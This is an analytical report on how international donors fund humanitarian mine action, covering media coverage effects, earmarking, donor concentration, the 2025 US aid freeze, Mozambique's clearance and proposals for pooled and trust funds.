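A lack of coverage could also increase annual allocations, which Scott, Bunce and Wright call the forgotten crisis effect. Some officials gave more to places such as Myanmar and the Sahel because they assumed that other governments followed the news and would neglect these places. If many donors reason this way, they can overcorrect. In the earlier example, ten donors who all sent their money to country B averted less than a third of the casualties they could have. Had they all sent it to A, they would have averted 9.5 out of a possible 10, so overcorrecting does little harm when the forgotten country is in greater need.

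There is little sign of this correction in mine action. Myanmar and Burkina Faso, in the Sahel, received very little in 2024, although humanitarian aid officials had named both places as deserving extra help. In many governments, different people manage mine action. Mines also tend to injure people one or two at a time, over years, which gives television little to show. However, donors such as Britain plan demining contracts well in advance, so a burst of coverage probably changes those contracts less than it changes emergency grants.

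### Coverage and UN appeals

The officials' claim that coverage hardly affects their main budgets is hard to reconcile with research on UN appeals, most of which concern long-running crises. Rost and Clarke tested three explanations together for how fully donors fund an appeal: need in the affected country, donors' interests and media coverage. All three mattered, but the link between coverage and funding held up best when they varied the analysis.

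Dellmuth and Rost (2026), in *How United Nations humanitarian funds can unlock more aid*, analyzed appeals from 2000 to 2021, adjusting for other social and political factors. They found that donors provided a larger share of the money requested for a crisis with 100,000 news articles a year than for one with 100, by 24 percentage points. On a $500 million appeal, that is $120 million. If the difference is spread evenly over each tenfold rise in articles, each rise accounts for 8 points, so a few hundred more stories make little difference to funding for a crisis that already gets heavy coverage.

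Rost and Clarke measured need in more detail than most earlier researchers. This strengthens the result, because with a crude measure, differences in severity would look like an effect of coverage. The number of refugees affected funding, but the number of displaced people did not. Refugees may cost more to support. They are also easier for foreign reporters to reach, and donors are more likely to fear that they will travel further. Countries with the worst human rights records received less of what their appeals requested, and more democratic countries received more. A donor may reasonably fear that an abusive government will steal or block aid, but people living under such a government often need help most.

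Rost and Clarke had no equivalent of the Olympics, which Eisensee and Strömberg used to separate the effect of news from its causes. Dellmuth and Rost cite Syria in 2016 as a crisis with 100,000 articles. Western aircraft were bombing Islamic State there at the time, so donors' involvement in the war explains some of the coverage and probably some of the money. Adjusting for trade or alliances does not fully remove that problem, so the 24 points are best read as an upper estimate of what the coverage itself added.

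Funding also depends heavily on where a crisis happens, whatever the news that year. The Center for Global Development attributes just under half of the variation in humanitarian funding to which country receives it. The rest reflects everything that changes from year to year, including need, so a sudden wave of stories can explain only part of it. Steady differences in news attention between countries may also affect funding, but they are hard to distinguish from steady differences in strategic interest or cost. In 2025, for example, donors funded six times as large a share of the UN plan for Ukraine as of the plan for Honduras, but those two figures don't show how much of the gap was due to news coverage.

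### Private donations

Private donors gave $6.7 billion in humanitarian aid in 2019, over a fifth of the total, according to Development Initiatives' *Private funding for international humanitarian assistance*. Individuals supplied 77% of it and gave nine-tenths of their money to charities rather than UN agencies. Few of them read needs assessments, so their giving probably follows the news more closely than government funding does. Bond (2025), the British network of aid organisations, published a call for the media to move beyond cultural familiarity and clickbait headlines. Familiarity could also affect donors directly, since people may give more readily to victims who seem like them.

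Charities can correct some of the skew from news coverage when they decide where to spend donations. Büthe, Major and de Mello e Souza (2012), in *The Politics of Private Foreign Aid*, studied how aid charities divided privately raised money between countries and found that need strongly shaped their choices. News coverage can still affect how much a charity raises, but its staff decide where to spend any money that donors have not tied to one disaster. Televised appeals can even help neglected countries if a charity uses them to recruit regular supporters and spends their later gifts in those countries.

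### The European Commission's list of forgotten crises

The European Commission's humanitarian aid department, DG ECHO, has tried to correct for missing coverage. Its Forgotten Crisis Assessment looks for crises that receive too little aid and political attention, partly because the media ignore them. DG ECHO's *Forgotten crisis* explains that most are long conflicts, and that they almost always affect minorities who live in worse conditions than the rest of the country.

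Analysts combine measures of the country's vulnerability, media coverage of the crisis and public aid received per person. The department's regional staff and field experts then add their judgement, so they can include a neglected minority in a country that looks well funded as a whole. Anna Jefferys of Save the Children, writing in the same conference volume as Olsen and colleagues, describes an early version that put the quarter of countries with the least coverage, the least donor support and the greatest needs into a high-priority group.

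The Commission's list draws on Europe Media Monitor, a system that tracks news coverage, and OCHA's database of contributions. CHA (2023), a German humanitarian research centre, notes that it remains unclear exactly how media coverage is calculated. This matters because a count of all articles would make a country with many stories about its football team seem less forgotten than it is, and because outsiders cannot check a ranking they cannot reproduce. The Norwegian Refugee Council (2025) bases its own list of neglected displacement crises on funding, media coverage and political will, meaning how seriously other governments try to resolve the crisis. A charity's list can embarrass donors, whereas the Commission has a budget to act on its own list.

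There is little evidence that the Commission's list of forgotten crises changes how it allocates aid. Jefferys reports that its aid to Tajikistan and Western Sahara, both on the list, increased in 2001, but the former Yugoslavia, which was not a forgotten crisis, still received the most. That early assessment also named Honduras among the countries most lacking in coverage, and more than twenty years later Honduras had the worst-funded UN plan. The Commission is only one donor, so it may have given its share while others did not.

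Olsen and colleagues found another hint that the Commission is less sensitive to the news than national governments. Between 2000 and 2001, its aid to Afghanistan roughly tripled, while aid from EU member states rose eightfold. They suggest that the Commission faces less pressure from voters and that governments can more easily add money during a financial year. Neither explanation depends on the list of forgotten crises.

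Even a consistent rise in aid after a crisis joined the list would be weak evidence that listing caused it. Crises make the list partly because their aid is low, and aid that is unusually low one year often recovers the next anyway. A fairer test would compare crises that narrowly made the list with those that narrowly missed it, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. The Commission could make this possible by publishing the full assessment scores alongside its allocations.

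## Countable results, earmarks and short grants

Even a donor ministry that is not swayed by allies or news coverage has to show taxpayers what their money bought. The villagers who use a path cleared of mines know whether the work was worthwhile, but they cannot vote in the donor country's elections. Few of the taxpayers who can vote there will ever see the path, so they depend on reports written by operators. An operator that wants another contract therefore has a reason to propose work that will look good in a report. It can measure a cleared field and count the mines it destroyed there, but it can only guess how many accidents it prevented.

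Rasmussen's *Whither HMA Policy?* describes this pressure on humanitarian mine action (HMA) from the perspective of a contractor, the American company Tetra Tech. It argues that governments face growing demands at home to show a return on foreign aid, and that saving people from mines is a weak selling point compared with other causes. Mines and other munitions killed about 2,100 people in 2016, while malaria killed 407,000 in Africa alone. Rasmussen recommends tracking more performance indicators and linking them to economic development, which would benefit Tetra Tech because it also sells development services.

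Operators have more influence over funding when donor ministries know less about the work. In 2010 the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, which advises governments on mine action, sent a questionnaire to 25 donors. *Mine Action Funding* (Devlin, 2010) analysed the answers of the 18 that replied, which supplied about 85% of international funding. Many had cut their mine action staff and relied heavily on operators to form an opinion. Most projects began as proposals from operators or affected governments. Ten of 16 donors reported some contact with ministries in the affected countries, but only two of 18 clearly said that they consulted those governments when deciding what to fund, and few mentioned asking local communities. Donors listed "donor visibility" among their minimum requirements for a proposal.

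### Clearance and risk education

Clearance programmes received 75% of international mine action money in 2024, capacity-building 9%, victim assistance 5% and risk education 2%. The results of capacity-building, such as improvements in a national mine action centre, are hard to count, and its share was as high as 9% largely because of Ukraine, which received $45.3 million of the $66.3 million given for this work. Outside Ukraine, capacity-building received about 4% of the money, close to its worldwide share before the 2022 invasion.

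Local charities received 2% directly, or $13.7 million. A ministry with few staff can supervise one large contract with HALO more easily than thirty small ones, so there is a practical reason for part of the preference for large contracts. This preference does more damage in places such as Myanmar, where foreign staff often cannot travel and local groups may be the only ones able to work.

There are good reasons to spend most of the money on clearance, which removes the danger for good and returns the land to use, while teachers must repeat safety lessons for every new class of children. The 2% for risk education also leaves out lessons within clearance projects. Projects that included some teaching received 61% of the clearance money. If lessons took 5% to 10% of that, the true share of risk education was about 4.5% to 7%.

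Published research does not settle which activity prevents more casualties per dollar, but a rough estimate is possible for clearance. Treaty members destroyed 105,640 anti-personnel mines in 2024. Donors gave $220 million for removing landmines and $571.3 million for clearance of all kinds, or $2,100 to $5,400 per mine. Both figures are crude, because affected states paid for some of this work and some of the donors' money went to countries outside the treaty. Most of those mines would never have hurt anyone. If one in a hundred would have, clearance cost between $210,000 and $540,000 per casualty averted, not counting the value of the cleared land.

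Donors spent $2.9 million on separate risk education projects in Myanmar that year. To match the lower clearance figure, the projects had to prevent only 14 casualties, less than 1% of the 2,029 that researchers recorded. If they prevented one casualty for every twenty recorded, each casualty prevented cost about $29,000. Risk education could therefore be more cost-effective than clearance in Myanmar even if deminers could work there safely.

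Lessons do much less for people who already know the danger. Powell and Carrier, in the same journal issue as Devlin and Naidoo's donor survey summary, *Mine-action Funding* (2010), describe Bosnians who knowingly use mined land because they need the income. They suggest lending such people safe farmland until deminers arrive. Lessons help children more. The yearly survey quoted by ABC News attributes children's accidents to curiosity, bravado and lack of awareness, and teaching can address the last of these. But GICHD warns in its guide to socio-economic approaches that a risk education programme can train many people cheaply and still fail in its purpose.

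The best share for risk education therefore varies by country, so the worldwide figure is a poor guide to whether donors have it right. It is more revealing that separate risk education projects received 1–2% of the money every year from 2020 to 2024, although casualties in Myanmar almost quadrupled between 2022 and 2024. ICBL, the campaign behind the yearly survey, complained to treaty members in 2025 that the share had stayed at 2% while the need grew in war zones where clearance is often impossible. Syria received only $0.5 million for separate risk education projects in 2024, just before families began returning in large numbers. One of the survey's researchers, quoted by ABC News, said that Syria needed to expand its clearance capacity radically. Risk education alone would probably not be enough there, because many families have little choice but to go back to mined land.

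### Care for the injured

Funding for victim assistance fell by 23% in 2024, to $36.4 million, and two-thirds of it went to Afghanistan, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen. Donors can argue that survivors also benefit from general aid for health and disability. Devlin found that many donors had moved long-term care out of their mine action budgets by 2010. If this general aid reaches survivors, victim assistance's 5% share of mine action funding is not evidence of skew.

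ICBL-CMC found little sign that general health programmes consistently reach survivors of explosives, especially in remote areas. Global Protection Cluster's *Protection Capacities Under Pressure* (2026) reports that most victims of explosives in Nigeria come from vulnerable groups with limited access to public services. General health spending is therefore likely to miss many of them. The report also states that survivors in several countries have received less help since the recent funding cuts.

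Emergency care is part of the same problem, and money spent on it could prevent deaths. The death rate among civilians injured by explosives has not fallen for decades, although military medicine has improved greatly, according to *Emergency Care Interventions for Victims of Explosive Ordnance Reduce Mortality*. The paper pooled 16 reports on 127,505 injured people in 13 countries and gave the effect of each measure as a ratio, where 1 means no difference to deaths and lower values mean fewer deaths. The ratio was 0.42 (plausible range 0.24 to 0.74) for having ordinary people take the injured to hospital and 0.52 for training in first response. It was 0.79 for systems that alert hospitals, but the range included 1, so they may not help at all.

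Demining teams already work near the accidents and have medics. Letting those medics train local drivers and neighbours might cost little, but *Synthesizing the Evidence Base to Enhance Coordination between Humanitarian Mine Action* identified few strategies for linking mine action with the health sector. Saving a life on the way to hospital does not increase the area an operator has cleared. Victim assistance has the strongest case of any activity for being underfunded, though the modelled gains may be smaller in countries where the nearest hospital has no surgeon.

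### Square metres and mines

GICHD's *Operational Efficiency in Mine Action* compares national programmes mainly by the square metres of land they release, and treats the explosives found as a by-product that helps to check whether teams chose the right land. It warns that such indicators do not measure whether the work achieved its purpose and should not be used to label a country's performance good or bad. GICHD's *Manual Mine Clearance Costings and Sensitivity Analysis* had already rejected the common practice of dividing a programme's cost by the area cleared, partly because programmes measure their work differently. Headlines still rely on totals of land cleared and mines destroyed, as MAG's did for 2025.

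Counting area rewards the clearance of large, open sites that are easy to reach and hold few mines. The 2024 Somali clearance, with four anti-personnel mines in 680,000 square metres, scores well by this measure. Some of that land may have held other munitions, and farmers may have benefited from knowing it was safe, but the work probably prevented few injuries.

Qala-i-Kashif, a former battleground beside a main road near Kabul, is a contrasting case. Paterson (2011), in a presentation for GICHD, describes 3,900 square metres contaminated with unexploded munitions, which caused up to 20 casualties before they were cleared in 2008–09. Clearance cost an estimated $1,600. Clearing the site soon after the 1994 fighting might have prevented those casualties for as little as $80 each. The site is now a market with about 75 stalls, which bring in some $50,000 a year in rent. Even if half of that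 goes on running costs, the clearance paid for itself in under a month.

By area, the Somali work counts for 174 times as much as Qala-i-Kashif. Area targets may not have caused the delay, since Afghanistan was at war for much of the time, but a team working to such targets would have had no reason to hurry. Qala-i-Kashif is also an exceptional case that Paterson picked to make a point. Many cost–benefit studies have judged clearance as a whole to be wasteful. *The value of statistical life and cost–benefit evaluations of landmine clearance* (2010) responds to that verdict with a survey of how rural Cambodians would trade money against the risk of dying in a mine accident. A study that instead values a poor farmer's life only by lost earnings will make almost any clearance look wasteful. Still, the gap between good and bad sites is so wide that choosing sites well probably matters more than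 the split between clearance and lessons.

Counting destroyed mines instead of area cleared removes the reward for clearing almost empty land. But it favours clearing dense military minefields, which may lie far from any village, over removing a single mine on the path to a well.

Casualties prevented would in principle be a better measure than area cleared, but it is easy to abuse. Recorded injuries from explosives in Colombia fell from more than 1,100 in 2006 to 368 in 2013, according to *Risk factors for unsafe behaviors toward grenades among rural populations*. Any programme that began in 2006 could have claimed credit for the whole fall, even if armed groups had laid fewer mines. Area cleared is a reasonable way to catch an operator that does no work, because an inspector can check the field, but it is a bad way to decide where the operator should go.

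Useful records of people are also harder to get than records of land. In the mid-1990s, aid organisations in Afghanistan had detailed American data on the terrain and fairly recent maps of the mines but, according to *Epidemiological geomatics in evaluation of mine risk education in Afghanistan*, lacked information about people and their behaviour. Donors in the 2010 survey said they cared less than before about the number of mines destroyed and more about the effect on people's lives, but complained that they lacked the baseline data to measure that effect.

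### Earmarking

Nine-tenths of international mine action money in 2024 went to particular countries. Twenty donors also reserved a combined $196.6 million for survey and clearance alone. An earmark does no harm if the donor chose well and conditions stay the same. But if fighting keeps clearance teams out of the minefields, money reserved for clearance cannot pay for lessons on mine risks or for ambulances unless the donor agrees to change the grant.

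The 2010 survey is the fullest record of how donors made these choices. Every donor except the United States, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, cited the treaty to justify its policy. Sixteen named their criteria for choosing priority countries. Five mentioned a country's commitment to the treaty, four mentioned need, four the humanitarian imperative and four their own geographic strategy. Hegedűs's ranking of motives, with the treaty first, need second and strategy third, is therefore based on very small differences.

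All but one of the donors said need was the main factor in their budgets. But 15 said the countries that received their mine aid were, to varying degrees, also partners for their other aid, and 15 said they chose both the country and the projects. Devlin attributed the preference for choosing countries partly to foreign policy and partly to a wish to concentrate on the neediest, and thought it helped explain why five or six countries received so much. Devlin used the term "orphans" for countries that met no donor's criteria.

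Parliaments seldom determined which countries donors prioritised. Only four of 15 donors, which provided about 15% of the funding, fixed their priority countries in the budget process. The others could have moved money towards greater need without a new law.

The survey is old, and donors' statements about the future were a poor guide. Devlin concluded from them that funding had probably peaked and would decline, but it reached a record $798 million in 2022. Donors' statements about their own motives deserve at least as much caution.

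### Separate budgets and short grants

Ten of the 12 donors that answered Devlin's question about unspent money could not carry it into the next year. An official with money left in the last months of the year has to find a project that is ready to start, which favours big operators and countries with existing programmes over countries like Guinea-Bissau. Ten of 14 donors could promise money for several years, though never more than five, and only seven could make multi-year programme arrangements. The European Commission planned in cycles, so a proposal that missed one could wait two years for the next.

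These problems persisted in June 2024, when donors, operators and national authorities met at Wilton Park, a conference centre run by the British foreign ministry. Wilton Park's *Donor Coordination* (2024) describes donors drawing on separate humanitarian, development and arms control budgets. Ministries decide at different times and attach different conditions, and each national mine action centre has to fit the funding into one plan. Even some of the best-run centres could not raise enough money for their plans. Some centres were also unprepared, since only 17 treaty members had costed plans.

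The budget that funds mine clearance can also be cut for reasons unrelated to mines. Germany pays for clearance out of its foreign ministry's humanitarian budget, which the government cut by more than half in 2025, as Kim Berg reports in the magazine *D+C*. Demining projects need to plan several years ahead, but emergency budgets can shrink within a year.

Of the 44 countries and territories that received mine action money in both 2023 and 2024, 35 saw the amount rise or fall by more than a fifth. Changes in reporting explain some of this, and a sudden rise can be the right response to a new war. But 17 countries lost more than a fifth of their funding, even though most land that was dangerous in 2023 was still dangerous in 2024. Operators that cannot count on next year's grant will tend to choose work they can finish and report during the current one.

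Wilton Park also says this system may favour the latest crisis over old minefields, and the funding totals give this some support. Laos, Cambodia, Vietnam and Sri Lanka, where the wars ended years ago, together received $628.9 million in 2015–2019 and $595.6 million in 2020–2024. Their share of international funding fell from about 22% to 17%. But the whole drop in dollars came from Laos, while the other three received more than before, so funding for old contamination does not always fall.

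One proposal from the meeting was an International Facility for Mine Action, modelled on a scheme that pays for vaccines. Donors would make long-term pledges, and the facility would use them to provide large sums early, so that a programme could hire deminers for years instead of months. This would ease the problems of short grants and mismatched decision dates. Wilton Park expects limits to remain on when, where and for how long donors can commit their traditional funding.

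## Dependence on a few donors, and pooled funds as a remedy

Longer grants would help operators bridge the gap between budget years, but they would not help much if a large donor stopped paying altogether. The damage would then depend on how concentrated the funding is, meaning the share that comes from the field's largest donor or few largest donors. Funding for mine action is highly concentrated, according to figures from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

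| Donor | 2024, US$ million | Share of 2024 money | Share of 2020–2024 money |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 198.1 | 26% | 35% |
| Germany | 100.4 | 13% | 11% |
| European Union | 67.0 | 9% | 11% |
| Norway | 57.9 | 8% | 7% |
| Switzerland | 45.3 | 6% | 4% |
| All five | 468.8 | 62% | 68% |

The five largest donors in 2023 gave 72% of the funding. About half of the drop to 62% comes from the fall in recorded American money. The other donors together gave $74 million more than in 2023, which offset two-thirds of that fall. But Saudi Arabia supplied half of the increase and spent most of its budget in Yemen, so the new money did not simply replace the old.

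### How one donor's preference becomes the field's

A country's share of all mine action money depends on how much each donor gives and what part of its budget it spends in that country. The United States gave 26% of the money in 2024 and spent 12% of its mine action budget in Laos, which came to 3.1% of the world total. All other donors together added 1.2 percentage points. Laos was a fairly small item in the American budget, but American money was 72% of what Laos received.

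Funding for individual activities also depends on a few donors. The European Union's $32.8 million for capacity-building made up half of the global total and went entirely to Ukraine. The United States put nine-tenths of its money into clearance and supplied 31% of all clearance funding.

Small changes in a large budget can make a large difference to neglected countries. One percentage point of the American budget was $2 million in 2024, more than Nigeria, Chad and Burkina Faso received from all donors together. A dominant donor that matched its funding closely to need could correct much of the skew without persuading other donors.

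Dependence on one donor is dangerous because no other donor offsets its mistakes. Take the earlier example, in which the best split of $10 million between countries A and B averts 10 casualties. Suppose that every donor puts all its money into one country and picks A nine times in ten. A single donor with the whole $10 million averts 8.9 casualties on average, but only 3.2 if it picks B. Ten donors with $1 million each, choosing independently, avert 9.8 on average, because a few wrong choices do little harm. Real donors are less independent. Fink and Redaelli found that they follow one another after disasters, and if the largest donor leads, many small donors give less protection than their number suggests.

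### The American freeze of 2025

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of all foreign aid, and a 90-day freeze followed. American-funded demining had halted around the world by the end of the month. The freeze affected much of the field, since the United States had funded 19 of the 33 treaty members with clearance duties in 2023, according to a presentation to treaty members, *Status of Global Mine Action Funding* (2025).

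Some programmes only stalled, but by December 2025 Ruth Bottomley, the Campaign's funding researcher, could name six countries where programmes had closed: Afghanistan, Iraq, Yemen, Colombia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe. *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high, driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar* (Le Poidevin, 2025), a Reuters report, attributes the closures in all six to the American cuts. All six were among the 19 countries that the United States had funded in 2023.

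Some mine action continued in these countries after the closures. In Yemen, for example, most of the money had come from Saudi Arabia, and HALO still had staff there in October 2026. Countries with fewer other donors were more vulnerable. US strategic interests do not explain the choice of countries very well, since Colombia and Iraq have both worked closely with Washington on security.

The freeze is sometimes blamed for too much. The 23% fall in victim assistance, which UN News mentions in its account of the funding crisis, came in 2024, before the freeze began. Any effect the freeze had on survivors was in addition to that fall.

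Berg reports that the United States later reapproved some of the suspended programmes. ABC News reported that American support for Cambodia had restarted by August 2026. Equipment for Ukraine followed in October. Resumed funding does not undo all the damage from a stop, because an operator that cannot pay its deminers for three months may have to dismiss them, and a half-finished survey may need repeating.

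Other donors were poorly placed to replace the lost funding. ICBL told treaty members in December 2025 that other major donors had cut their mine action funding or were considering it, and Bottomley expected that every affected country might receive less in 2026. Operators worldwide released less land in 2025 than in 2024, according to MAG. The freeze probably contributed, but clearance was already falling in 2024, before the US stopped paying.

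The members of the Mine Ban Treaty have been steadier donors. They gave about half of all international funding in both 2015–2019 and 2020–2024, not counting the European Union's own contributions, and their total rose from $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion. But much of the recent growth went to Ukraine, so funding for other countries has not been steady.

### Many donors and no common plan in Mozambique

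Having more donors reduces dependence on one government, but it can cause problems when nobody coordinates them, as in Mozambique. The country's war for independence and the civil war that ended in 1992 left mines across its territory, and many operators with different backers cleared them over the next two decades. Mozambique declared itself free of mines in 2015, the only country to go from heavy contamination to none.

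Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and Papaioannou (2025), in *Landmines and Spatial Development*, mapped every area in Mozambique that surveyors had suspected of contamination and recorded when operators worked on each one. The country has no reliable yearly income figures for small areas, so they measured economic activity by the brightness of lights at night, seen from satellites. They compared how brightness changed in each place before and after clearance.

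Lights grew brighter after clearance. They had not been brightening in the years before the deminers came, which counts against the possibility that operators went first to places that were already recovering. Lights also did not brighten where teams investigated land that earlier surveys had wrongly marked as mined. Those places had the vehicles, wages and visitors too, so spending by the demining teams probably does not explain the increase.

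Most of the gain came from clearing roads, railways and markets. Mines on a road harm people far away, because traders must take a longer route or stay at home. Chiovelli and colleagues measured this effect with market access, a standard tool in trade economics. It adds up the people a place can trade with, giving less weight to those who cost more to reach.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inland district trades with a port of 100,000 people, and that the port's contribution to the district's market access is its population divided by the hours of travel. If mines force lorries onto a 40-hour detour, the port contributes 2,500. Clearing the direct road cuts the journey to ten hours and raises the contribution to 10,000. The district gains although nobody removed a mine inside it, and a comparison of cleared with uncleared places would miss that gain or even treat it as evidence against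 clearance.

Operators may have chosen to open roads to places that were about to grow anyway, so Chiovelli and colleagues also looked only at changes in market access from removing mines that nobody could have planned around. These mines were in areas previously thought safe, far from those found by nationwide surveys. In their simulations of the whole economy, clearance brought large gains only when the model included market access, and the effect on the cleared land itself was much smaller. London Business School's *Hidden barriers to growth* describes the same result in plainer terms.

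The order of work therefore mattered. *Land Mines and Spatial Development* (Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and Papaioannou, 2017), an early version of the study, called the clearance "non-coordinated and non-strategically planned". Simulations in the published paper indicate that Mozambique lost significant income because operators did not open the transport routes first. With the same number of deminers, the country could have had the gains years earlier. The study recommends coordinating clearance centrally and giving priority to areas that help trade, and it extends this advice to Ukraine.

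There are good reasons not to apply this everywhere. Night lights don't measure injuries, so a plan that put trade first would have the same weakness as any ranking by economic gain. The best order is also easier to find afterwards, with a complete map of the mines, than it was in 1992, when nobody had one. And the uncoordinated effort did finish, while better-planned programmes elsewhere have not.

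Coordination does not require a single donor, because a national mine action centre with a good plan can direct money from ten donors if they let it. London Business School's *Clearing landmines for growth* presents the study as a guide to directing funding, but Mozambique's problem could also arise under one large donor if it hired several operators and let each choose its own sites.

### How pooled funds work

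A pooled fund combines money from several donors, and a manager allocates it. In principle, donors with no staff to study minefields can contribute without each choosing a country, and the manager can see which places other donors have missed.

The best-known pooled fund in emergency aid is the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund. Governments pay in, traditionally without naming a country, and the UN's relief chief decides where the money goes. One part pays for quick responses to new or fast-worsening crises. A smaller part, the window for underfunded emergencies, pays for crises that other donors have neglected. Twice a year, UN staff compare how fully donors have funded each crisis with how severe it is, using the index described earlier. The relief chief then chooses the countries, and the UN's senior relief official in each one proposes what to pay for. The grants go to UN agencies,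 which may pass some on to charities.

A country-based fund covers a single country, and the senior relief official there allocates the money, including to local charities. The emergency fund for Myanmar is one example.

Mine action has its own pooled fund, the UN Voluntary Trust Fund for Assistance in Mine Action, run by the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS). In 2024, UNMAS received about $28.2 million from 26 donors through this fund and several others, which was under 4% of international funding for mine action. Andorra, Estonia, Liechtenstein and Poland gave through UNMAS, which suggests that pooling helps governments with small sums to give and few staff to take part.

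The window for underfunded emergencies follows need more closely than direct grants do, almost by design, because its staff look first for need and missing money. There is less evidence on results. In 2024 the mine action trust fund supported 13 countries and territories, seven of them in sub-Saharan Africa: Burkina Faso, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Mali, Nigeria, Somalia and Sudan. The fund therefore seems to favour a region that direct donors largely pass over.

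But a listed country can still receive very little money, as Burkina Faso did. Chad, Guinea-Bissau, Mauritania and Niger were not on the list, and the programmes that UNMAS (2026) highlights in its latest annual report do not include Burkina Faso or Mali. UNMAS works largely where the UN already has a mission or a relief operation, so the countries it covers may partly reflect the UN's presence.

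The size of a pooled fund limits how much even a manager with perfect judgement can correct. In the example of A and B, suppose direct donors give A only a tenth of their money, which averts 6 casualties instead of 10. A pooled fund now takes part of the same $10 million and spends it all in A. The last column shows the result if direct donors then give A less because they still want it to get a tenth of all the money.

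| Share of the money in the pooled fund | Casualties averted if direct donors ignore the fund | Casualties averted if direct donors offset it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2% | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 30% | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| 50% | 9.2 | 8.9 |

A fund with a tenth of the money would recover a quarter of the loss, which is good value. Direct donors could cancel the whole gain if they treated the fund's work as a reason to leave. But Dellmuth and Rost argue that UN humanitarian funds can also draw in more aid from others, and donors who follow one another might well follow a fund too. As with the Commission's list of forgotten crises, this is hard to test because unusually low funding often recovers anyway.

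Pooled funds also have drawbacks. They place another organisation, with its own staff costs, between the donor and the field. Ministers who want their country's aid to be visible cannot easily claim credit for a small share of a grant. A manager such as UNMAS, which also runs programmes, has some incentive to fund its own.

Pooled funds also depend on donors' goodwill. Contributions to the mine action trust fund fell from $125 million to $46 million over the seven years to 2025, according to a UN report described in DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence*. The UN evidently counts more broadly than the Campaign does, but a difference in counting alone can hardly explain a fall of nearly two-thirds. International funding for mine action grew over much of that period.

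### Pooled money with a country list

Donors can also put conditions on pooled money. In late December 2025, the United States pledged $2 billion for humanitarian aid through UN-run funds and attached an initial list of 17 countries, the Associated Press reported. The list included Bangladesh, Haiti, Syria and Ukraine but not Afghanistan.

A fund manager who receives money on these terms can still choose between food and medicine, or between districts. But the donor chooses the countries, and the largest differences in mine action are between countries. The list may be reasonable, since several of the countries on it were in severe crisis. But it removes the main advantage of a pooled fund, which is that someone other than the donor can move money to whichever place has fallen behind.

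Funds that cover one country are restricted in a similar way. Ukraine had at least four channels that pooled donors' money for mine action and other work, including a UN humanitarian fund and a recovery fund. Afghanistan and Sudan also had UN-managed funds that paid for mine action in 2024. Such funds can prevent ten donors from sending ten teams to the same district, as happened in Mozambique. They cannot move money from Ukraine to Niger, because donors choose the country when they pay into the fund.

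Some governments fund several countries through one programme instead of pooling money with other donors. The Netherlands gave $28.4 million in 2024 to a programme covering 16 countries, but the Dutch government does not report how much each received. The Campaign records no money reaching Guinea-Bissau, one of the 16, so a little Dutch money may have gone there without appearing in the totals. Programmes like this let a ministry move money between countries more easily than separate grants would, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

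In June 2026 UNMAS still described donor funding as "highly concentrated and largely earmarked". In its statement to treaty members, *Consultations on the Feasibility of the Establishment of a Voluntary Trust Fund* (2026), it asked for more unearmarked funding.

### A trust fund for clearance duties

The statement was part of a debate about a new fund for treaty members that cannot find donors. Six African members, Chad, Ethiopia, Mauritania, Niger, Nigeria and Senegal, together received less than 1% of international mine action money in 2019–2023, according to *Status of Global Mine Action Funding*. In October 2024, MAG's *Food for Thought* proposed a fund in which several donors would support countries close to finishing clearance, based on the plans in those countries' extension requests. A month later, the treaty's members agreed at Siem Reap, Cambodia, to study the idea. Norway supported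 it and said a fund might also attract new donors.

Norway has led the study since 2025, with Algeria, Colombia, the Netherlands and Switzerland. The progress report from their Voluntary Trust Fund (VTF) Working Group, *Explore the feasibility of establishing a voluntary trust fund*, outlines how the fund could work. The fund would support members that receive little or no foreign money, have limited means of their own and could finish within one to five years. It might also pay for work that would greatly speed up completion in countries that have struggled for longer. It would not pay for long-term running costs or infrastructure.

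A government and an operator would apply to the fund together. A committee of five to ten treaty members from different regions would choose the projects, and the treaty's small support office in Geneva would manage the money with one extra programme officer. Applicants would have to submit their yearly treaty reports. The model is a fund under the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of weapons.

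The neglected countries meet these criteria to varying degrees. Guinea-Bissau fits them best, with its three-year plan for $7.6 million, and Niger's minefield at Madama would also qualify. Chad probably has too much mined land to finish in five years. Burkina Faso cannot finish while armed groups keep laying mines. Eritrea would have to start reporting again. Peru and Ecuador are close to completion, but the group suggests limiting support to the UN's "least developed countries", and neither is one. Myanmar and Syria have the most casualties in the world but could not apply because they have not joined the treaty.

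The fund would therefore correct one kind of neglect but not the worst kind. Its purpose is to help poor governments meet a legal duty, which may not prevent the most harm. Its criteria do not distinguish between Guinea-Bissau's inhabited provinces and Niger's desert. Wilton Park recorded a related objection, that some donors would struggle to justify paying into such a fund where the humanitarian or development need was not compelling. It also noted that the Arms Trade Treaty fund is small.

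The money required is small too. Guinea-Bissau's and Niger's plans would together cost about $3 million a year at first, or about 2% of the $147 million that Norway, the Netherlands and Switzerland gave for mine action in 2024. These donors could have funded both plans directly at any time. If the cost of assessing and supervising tiny projects put them off, a shared fund solves the problem. If they had higher priorities, a shared fund would help only if their legislators found a treaty fund easier to approve.

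The United Kingdom raised a similar doubt in its *Statement* (2025) to the treaty's annual meeting in December 2025. It saw merit in exploring the idea further but wanted better evidence of demand and of donors' support, and it warned against interfering with existing programmes. If donors paid into the fund by cutting grants for Angola or Cambodia, the fund would only move money between needy countries, and the gain would depend on which ones lost it.

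The charity Norwegian People's Aid (NPA) answers that a fund would let governments with little to give combine small sums for countries that the major donors overlook. Mine Action Review (2025) also supports the fund, in a statement that NPA delivered on its behalf. MAG and NPA are among the three largest operators and might carry out the projects, so their support is weaker evidence that donors will pay. The small governments that already give through UNMAS are better evidence that some would.

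UNMAS also cautioned that money alone does not finish clearance where a country lacks a basic survey or has outdated standards. Such a country could spend a short grant and still not know how much land remained. This is a risk in Guinea-Bissau, where surveyors have yet to measure many suspected areas. UNMAS offered to host the new fund as a separate window inside its own. This would save start-up costs and bring money into UNMAS's fund, which has been losing it.

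Supporters add that the promise of help could persuade affected countries to join the treaty. Recent events are weak evidence for or against this. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined without any such fund, and the five countries that left cited security concerns that a clearance grant would not have addressed.

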